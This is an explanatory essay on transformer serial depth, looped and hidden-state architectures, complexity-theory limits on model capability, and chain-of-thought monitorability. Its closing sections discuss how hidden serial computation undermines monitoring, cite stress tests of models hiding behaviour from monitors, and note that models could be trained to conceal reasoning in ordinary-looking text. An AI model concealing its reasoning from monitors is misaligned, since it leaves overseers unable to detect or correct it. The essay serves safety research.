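Two recent Chinese models have unusually high serial depth for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 uses a relative of the Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid. A tree of products can evaluate these layers, so they increase depth only moderately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is deep because a normalisation routine adds 100 steps twice in each of its 61 layers, for 12,200 in total. Each run of the routine handles just 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't carry out complicated reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. A better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

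### Looped layers in GPT-6 Astra

A looped transformer can easily increase depth much faster than this trend. Running the whole stack of layers $k$ times before each token multiplies the depth by $k$. The model stays within TC0 as long as $k$ is fixed.

Loops and extra layers have different effects in practice, however. Le and colleagues describe a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues between a 12-layer block run twice and 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model had the same depth but about half as many parameters in its layers. This made it worse at predicting text but did not hurt its performance on mathematical word problems, where it scored higher (34.3 against 29.3).

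In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra, which was about to be released. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

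If this is accurate, it rules out anything like continuous latent reasoning over long texts, which would increase depth by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Depth could still have increased substantially. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the rate open-weight models have been getting deeper, even a doubling would take years.

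Critics and defenders of looping disagree about whether it is worse than adding layers. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, argues that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as adding ordinary layers or using a larger model does. This seems right for any given depth, since 32 layers run twice and 64 layers run once allow equally long chains of hidden computation.

A developer can add serial depth more easily to a looped model than to an ordinary one. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, worries that the number of loops is a "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could easily turn up. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), which quotes Greenblatt, adds that making an ordinary model deeper slows all of its training, whereas a developer could train a looped model with few loops and increase the number later.

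Published models give mixed evidence on how many loops a model can use. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards. But the essay's literature survey, compiled by the AI model Claude Fable, lists later models that used far fewer, including Ouro with four and the 20-billion-parameter Loopie with two. Some other designs performed unpredictably when run for more loops than they used in training.

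Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom the essay also quotes, makes a more basic objection. Specialists in circuit complexity told him that a depth limit rules out little unless it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is no real limit. The A5 constructions support this, since one layer repeated 18 times can multiply 262,144 permutations. On this view, GPT-4 was already too deep for a theorem to exclude much hidden reasoning at realistic lengths, so evidence that models can't do such reasoning has to come from tests.

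There is also no agreed threshold. The essay cites a proposal by Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, to count a model as relying mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. Roger counts about 400 operations in a pass of GPT-3, so this limit would allow 250 loops. It would allow only 12 under Sheffield and colleagues' formula.

Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked for an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought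 for serial reasoning, all else being equal.

OpenAI's later disclosures didn't settle the matter. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at the company, attributed the decline to more capable models and not to architecture changes, as Gizmodo reported. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave three reasons:

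- Models now mix reasoning with tool use and communication, which developers have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining has made them much smarter without any written reasoning.

The essay doesn't mention looping or depth. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still had to rely on press reports for the architecture. They thought the public evidence was consistent with extra depth being a significant cause.

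Greenblatt observed that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Either more depth or better use of the same depth could explain this. OpenAI could distinguish between the two by varying the number of loops in one model and measuring how its performance without written reasoning changes.

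In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes. Companies would report it as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated the same way. Outside evaluators could verify the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. Companies would still have to report the largest number of loops at which the model works well, because the number currently used wouldn't by itself address Greenblatt's concern.

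### Passing hidden states from token to token

A more radical design appeared in August. When a standard transformer chooses a token, it discards the top layer's vector and returns only the token to the first layer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, return both. If $h_{t-1}$ is the previous top-layer vector and $e_t$ the vector for the token just chosen, the next input is

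$$(W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t),$$

where $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. In their model, a token carries about 17 bits, while the hidden state has 1,536 values, or about 25,000 bits at 16 bits each. The extra work adds less than 1% to the cost of generating a token.

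The model still writes ordinary text, but the text no longer interrupts the hidden path. A result from the top layer at one token can enter the bottom layer at the next, pass through the whole stack and continue to the token after that. With 24 layers and 1,000 generated tokens, the longest hidden path runs through 24,000 layers instead of 24. Wang and colleagues state that their design adds no asymptotic depth to text generation, which is true of total depth because ordinary generation also takes 1,000 passes in sequence. But the design does increase opaque depth, which counts only the stretches without a readable break. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder.

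Training such a model one token at a time would be very slow. Wang and colleagues instead trained it as an ordinary transformer for most of the run. They then made two or three passes over each text, processing all its tokens in parallel within each pass. Each pass after the first received the previous pass's top-layer vectors, shifted by one position. When they trained with at most two passes, the feedback became unstable after many repetitions. Using three passes in 3% of the batches fixed this.

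They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the best version scored 73.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% for a standard model trained on the same number of tokens and 70.1% for one trained on a trillion. The extra passes raised its training compute to the equivalent of 600 billion tokens, which is more than the first standard model used but less than the second. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored slightly below the trillion-token model. Before instruction tuning, it often wrote shorter solutions, as one would expect if hidden states replaced some of the written steps.

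Another of their experiments suggests that the model used little of its new depth. They took four solutions averaging 420 tokens and tried to reconstruct the model's stored attention vectors in parallel passes, without repeating the generation token by token. Three passes were enough to reproduce the most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. If the model had relied on hidden chains hundreds of tokens long, three passes could not have recovered them. The architecture allows longer chains, but the model may have had little chance to learn them because training never ran more than three passes.

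## What the results imply for forecasts of AI capability

The theorems support forecasts about time, cost and the visibility of a model's reasoning. They do not imply either of the broader forecasts that complexity theory has prompted: that certain tasks will stay out of reach of language models however large they become, or that a model with enough tokens can do anything a computer can.

### Tasks that no amount of scaling can reach

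Marcus (2023), in *LLMs and computation complexity*, made an early version of the pessimistic argument on the forum LessWrong:

1. A language model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the token is to predict.
2. Each new token involves a look at all the earlier ones, so writing $n$ tokens takes about $n^2$ work.
3. The model therefore can't solve problems that take much more than $n^2$ steps.

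Marcus gave an example of a question he considered impossible, which asked for the result of applying SHA-1, a function that scrambles text into a fixed-length code, 500 times in a row to "abc123". He argued that if a model could fill in the answer directly, computers could solve every problem in constant time.

As a commenter replied, this doesn't follow. Five hundred is a fixed number, so a large enough transformer could contain a circuit that applies SHA-1 500 times. At most, the argument rules out a single model that handles any number of repetitions. Marcus conceded the point but doubted that training could find such a circuit. An almost correct version of SHA-1 gives a completely wrong output, so gradient descent has no gradual improvements to follow.

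The example still works for current models. SHA-1 has 80 rounds, each of which depends on the one before, so applying it 500 times takes 40,000 sequential rounds. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a serial depth above 17,000, so none could follow the procedure in one forward pass. A model that can run code could compute the result by writing a few lines of code.

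Marcus knew that written steps help. GPT-4 squared a 3×3 matrix correctly when it showed its work and got every entry wrong when it didn't. But Marcus thought this method was too slow to matter much, and expected more from the model's ability to write code. Another commenter observed that people can also do only a limited amount of computation in a limited time. People get around this by writing things down, and Marcus agreed that the comparison was fair. The limits of a person or a model working without written steps are a poor guide to what either can do with them.

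### The theorem in "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, turned a similar argument into a theorem. They assume that a model of width $d$ performs about $N^2 d$ operations on a prompt of $N$ tokens, whatever the prompt is about. They conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task of size $n < N$ that requires at least $n^3$ operations.

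The paper went largely unnoticed for months. After Wired covered it, Landymore wrote on the website Futurism, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, that the paper claimed to prove a hard limit on what agents can do.

The main mistake in *Hallucination Stations* is treating $N^2 d$, the amount of computation in one forward pass, as a limit on the whole response, when a model runs another pass for every token it writes. In a discussion of the paper on the programming forum Lobsters, hwayne compared this to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

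The theorem also fails for a single pass. If $n$ is smaller than both $N$ and $d$, a task that takes $n^3$ steps is within the assumed limit of $N^2 d$. In Sikka and Sikka's example of matrix multiplication, multiplying two 100×100 matrices the usual way takes a million multiplications, but the prompt contains 20,000 numbers, so $N^2$ is at least 400 million. Another of their examples is counting the possible strings of length $k$ over an alphabet of $n$ tokens. Listing them all would take exponentially long, but the count can be computed directly as $n^k$.

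The formula also doesn't match their own measurement. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model with a width of 3,072, performed 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, while $N^2 d$ gives fewer than 900,000. The formula counts only the comparisons between tokens, but on short prompts almost all the operations come from multiplying vectors by the learned matrices.

Sikka and Sikka's proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. The theorem guarantees that, for any given number of steps, some problems take more, but it doesn't show that every task on Sikka and Sikka's list is such a problem. Tomlinson and colleagues apply the theorem correctly. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least $t(n)$ steps, and a forward pass takes about $n^2$, then a chain of thought must have at least about $t(n)/n^2$ tokens. A problem that needs $n^3$ steps therefore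 needs at least on the order of $n$ reasoning tokens, which is often a modest number.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit they describe, because each step still has the same limited complexity and token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. But a model can do more computation in total by taking more steps, even if each step is limited. They are often right that token budgets are too small, though budgets can be increased.

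They also argue that agents can't check each other's work on such tasks, because checking would take as long as solving. hwayne objects that checking can be much easier. For matrices, one can test whether $AB = C$ by picking a random vector $v$ and comparing $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. This takes only about $n^2$ steps, and repeating the test a few times catches almost any error.

Sikka and Sikka's main example, confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, is harder to check than that. But they assume the agent compares about $10^{17}$ routes one at a time. A method from 1962 takes about $n^2 2^n$ steps, or 420 million for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds. Because the number of steps grows exponentially, this method also becomes impractical with enough cities, as does any known exact method on the worst cases, whether a person, a program or a language model carries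 it out.

Another impossibility argument uses no property of transformers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves a theorem by diagonalisation. The proof lists all possible models and all possible prompts, then defines the correct answer to prompt $i$ as something other than what model $i$ outputs. Every model is then wrong at least once, and a refinement makes each one wrong infinitely often. The same construction works against every computer program, because the "correct" answers are chosen to contradict the program's outputs. But even infinitely many errors can be rare enough that users almost never encounter one, which is the point made in the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

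### How the predictions have fared

Results in mathematics have contradicted Marcus's prediction that written steps, better prompts and larger models would not provide enough computation for superhuman performance on important problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem, in one attempt in May 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the model reasoned without a proof assistant. The AI proofs in complexity theory followed in the autumn.

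Marcus had allowed for one exception, that models might go much further if they became good at coding. According to Quanta Magazine, agents have since transformed software engineering, so that exception covers part of what has happened.

Marcus also gave language models no chance against the chess program Stockfish, because they can't search deeply enough. Complexity classes don't apply here, since an ordinary chessboard has finitely many positions. A better argument is that Stockfish examines positions with far less computation than a model needs to write about them. This puts an unaided model at a great disadvantage, but an agent with a computer could run Stockfish.

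Sikka and Sikka argue that some tasks are beyond language models, such as finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Claude has since discovered a faster algorithm for this problem and verified the main results. Designing an algorithm is different from executing it by hand on a large network, but Claude's work is hard to reconcile with their view that agents can't verify work of this difficulty.

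Sikka and Sikka cited Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking* as evidence that reasoning models hit a limit. The paper found that accuracy collapsed on larger puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Moving $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so a full solution for 20 disks has more than a million moves. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that models run out of output tokens on such puzzles, and Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, attributed the collapse to artifacts of the experiment. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the Apple team found that models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles even when they had tokens left. Bubeck attributes the result to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem.

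### From Turing-completeness to unlimited ability

Replies to the pessimists can also overstate what models will do. hwayne writes that a model can eventually solve any decidable problem if it makes enough predictions, which is correct in principle if the model's memory can grow. This claim is much weaker than the position that *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* attributes to the "LLM Scaler", who expects models with enough scale and supporting software to improve without bound on all tasks.

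Turing-completeness is too common to support forecasts of AI capability. Rule 110, for example, is a row of cells that are each on or off, and each cell updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules cover all the cases. The system is Turing-complete, but nobody expects it to do research. Likewise, the Turing-completeness of Flan-U-PaLM with external memory was not a sign that the model was clever.

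A Turing-complete system has some program for any computable task, but Turing completeness places no limit on the program's running time. For example, 50 yes-or-no variables have about $10^{15}$ possible settings. At 100 tokens per second, writing one token for each setting would take more than 300,000 years.

The model also has to find and follow the right procedure. Tomlinson and colleagues stress that even if a problem breaks down into easy steps, a model may not take those steps. When they told GPT-5.2 to think step by step with its internal reasoning off, it often found the efficient method for triplet matching by itself. On the majority task, it tended to guess a total instead of counting, even though training had probably taught it to count when it reasoned internally.

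Long computations also require very high reliability. To finish a million steps without an uncorrected error even half the time, a model must average fewer than one such error per 1.4 million steps. Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku solver came close to comparable reliability, but only on one task with a rigid format. Checking and backtracking make the requirement easier to meet if the model detects its mistakes.

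### What long chains cost

One commenter on Marcus's post proposed asking how large a problem an affordable model can solve. That question is a better basis for forecasts because budgets are finite and complexity theory can often describe how the required computation grows with problem size.

Tomlinson and colleagues conclude from their linear bounds for majority, triplet matching and reachability that any fixed budget of reasoning tokens will fail on long enough inputs, however well developers compress the reasoning. Compression can still reduce the number of tokens by a constant factor, which may be large.

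The table extrapolates linearly from two of their results for triplet matching. Gemini 2.5 Pro used roughly 8,500 tokens for 101 numbers, and a 200-word limit (about 270 tokens) was enough for GPT-5.2. The table assumes 100 tokens per second and a price of $10 per million tokens.

| Numbers in the list | At Gemini's rate | At the rate of the 200-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 85 seconds, 9 cents | 3 seconds, 0.3 cents |
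| 10,000 | 2.3 hours, $8 | 4.5 minutes, 27 cents |
| 1 million | 10 days, $840 | 7.4 hours, $27 |

The figures at the bottom of the table are too favorable to the model, because each new token has to attend to all the previous ones. If the chain's length is proportional to the input's, the total attention computation grows at least as the square of the input length. In both columns, the chain for a million numbers would also exceed a million-token context window. An ordinary program solves the same problem in about a second, so the practical forecast is that models will use code for such tasks.

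Using more tokens doesn't by itself mean more useful work. Lichtenberg's *‘You just hired a million bad employees’* (2026) describes a brief era of "tokenmaxxing" in business that had the opposite of its promised effect. Lower bounds give the minimum number of tokens a model needs for a task, but they don't show how much a company gains by using more.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

A model has to generate the tokens of a single chain of thought one after another. At 100 tokens per second, it writes about 8.6 million tokens a day. A thousand times as much hardware allows a thousand such chains, but it doesn't make one chain a thousand times longer.

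In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that AI progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They criticise the habit of reporting a model's computation as one total, because it treats width and depth as interchangeable.

A problem is inherently serial if it lies outside NC, the class of problems that can be solved efficiently in parallel. This definition is stricter than the one used in most experiments on serial tasks, and it classes even the A5 word problem as parallel. P contains inherently serial problems only if NC and P differ, which is conjectured but not proven.

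Some of the examples Liu and colleagues use are well established. Predicting a cell of Rule 110 after $n$ steps is complete for P, so under the conjecture nobody can skip far ahead. Physics can be just as hard to predict, because colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation. Liu and colleagues apply this to video. A model that keeps track of every object only has to advance the scene by one frame, but if it loses track of an object that goes out of view, it may have to replay everything since the last sighting.

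The argument is less convincing for school mathematics, where a typical problem has only a handful of steps, well within the depth of a large model. Liu and colleagues observe that a word problem can be written as a graph of dependent calculations, and that evaluating such graphs is P-complete in general. They acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, that a parallel method may handle most real instances, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. For problems harder than P, the total amount of computation is the obstacle, whether or not it is serial.

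They also cite experiments that don't depend on the classification. In one, longer chains of thought beat majority votes over several shorter ones on four mathematics benchmarks, using the same total number of tokens. In another, a network with 8 layers of width 256 controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. Both results fit the hypothesis, as does Mirtaheri and colleagues' theorem about short parallel chains. Neither experiment shows that the tasks are inherently serial, since longer chains also give a model a chance to correct itself, and voting can't fix an error that most of the chains share.

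A step-by-step procedure doesn't always increase a model's capacity for serial computation. Diffusion models generate an output by removing noise from it in many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network used in each round is limited to TC0, the whole model can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many rounds. This is because, when the complexity of the output stays fixed, the result converges so quickly that a constant number of rounds comes close enough to the final answer. The theorem doesn't cover outputs whose complexity grows with the problem, or networks that have learned something other than the standard denoising task.

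If the hypothesis is right, forecasts based on total computing power will be too optimistic about tasks with long chains of dependent steps. For these tasks, faster chips with less delay in moving data would matter more than larger clusters. But the hypothesis is not a reason to expect a general slowdown, because it doesn't cover how many sequential steps valuable tasks need. Proving a theorem or writing a program may take far fewer sequential steps than simulating a physical system exactly.

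### Whether hard tasks require readable reasoning

The depth limit also underlies a forecast about safety. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers can catch some dangerous behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, because hard tasks force the model to reason in text. The argument needs three premises:

- Severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, require long serial reasoning.
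- A model can do only a limited amount of serial reasoning between one token and the next.
- People or monitoring software can understand what the tokens mean.

With latent reasoning, the premise that a model can do only limited reasoning between tokens no longer holds. Looping weakens that premise in proportion to the number of loops, so OpenAI's assurance that it limited looping in Astra matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a memory of unreadable vectors would have a similar effect. The model could read an item, process it further and store it again, so the hidden computation behind that item could grow with every query.

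Even with an ordinary transformer, it is unclear how much reasoning a severe harm requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that low-depth circuits can't solve a general form of planning, under standard conjectures. This supports the premise for large enough plans, but it doesn't show whether a particular cyberattack needs more than the thousands of steps in one forward pass. Models can also do increasingly more without writing anything. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says these gains already cast doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring.

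The premise about understanding the tokens is unproven. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. The magazine also describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answer. The necessary computation may happen outside those steps, so relying on them could mislead a monitor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor while doing tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. These results are better evidence for monitoring than the depth limit alone, but they cover only the models and tasks tested. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model to conceal its reasoning would eventually work, because transformers can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

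Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile from the start. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak named latent reasoning, a drift away from legible English, and the side effects of training as threats. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds faulty rewards, which can make the text less informative without any change to the architecture.

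Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline in monitorability. In the experiments in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, training for monitorability improved it, both in models where it had declined and in models where it hadn't. It is still unknown whether the improvement would survive further training or hold up against a model that tries to evade the monitor. Such training can encourage a model to write down its reasoning, but only a limit on hidden serial computation can force it to.
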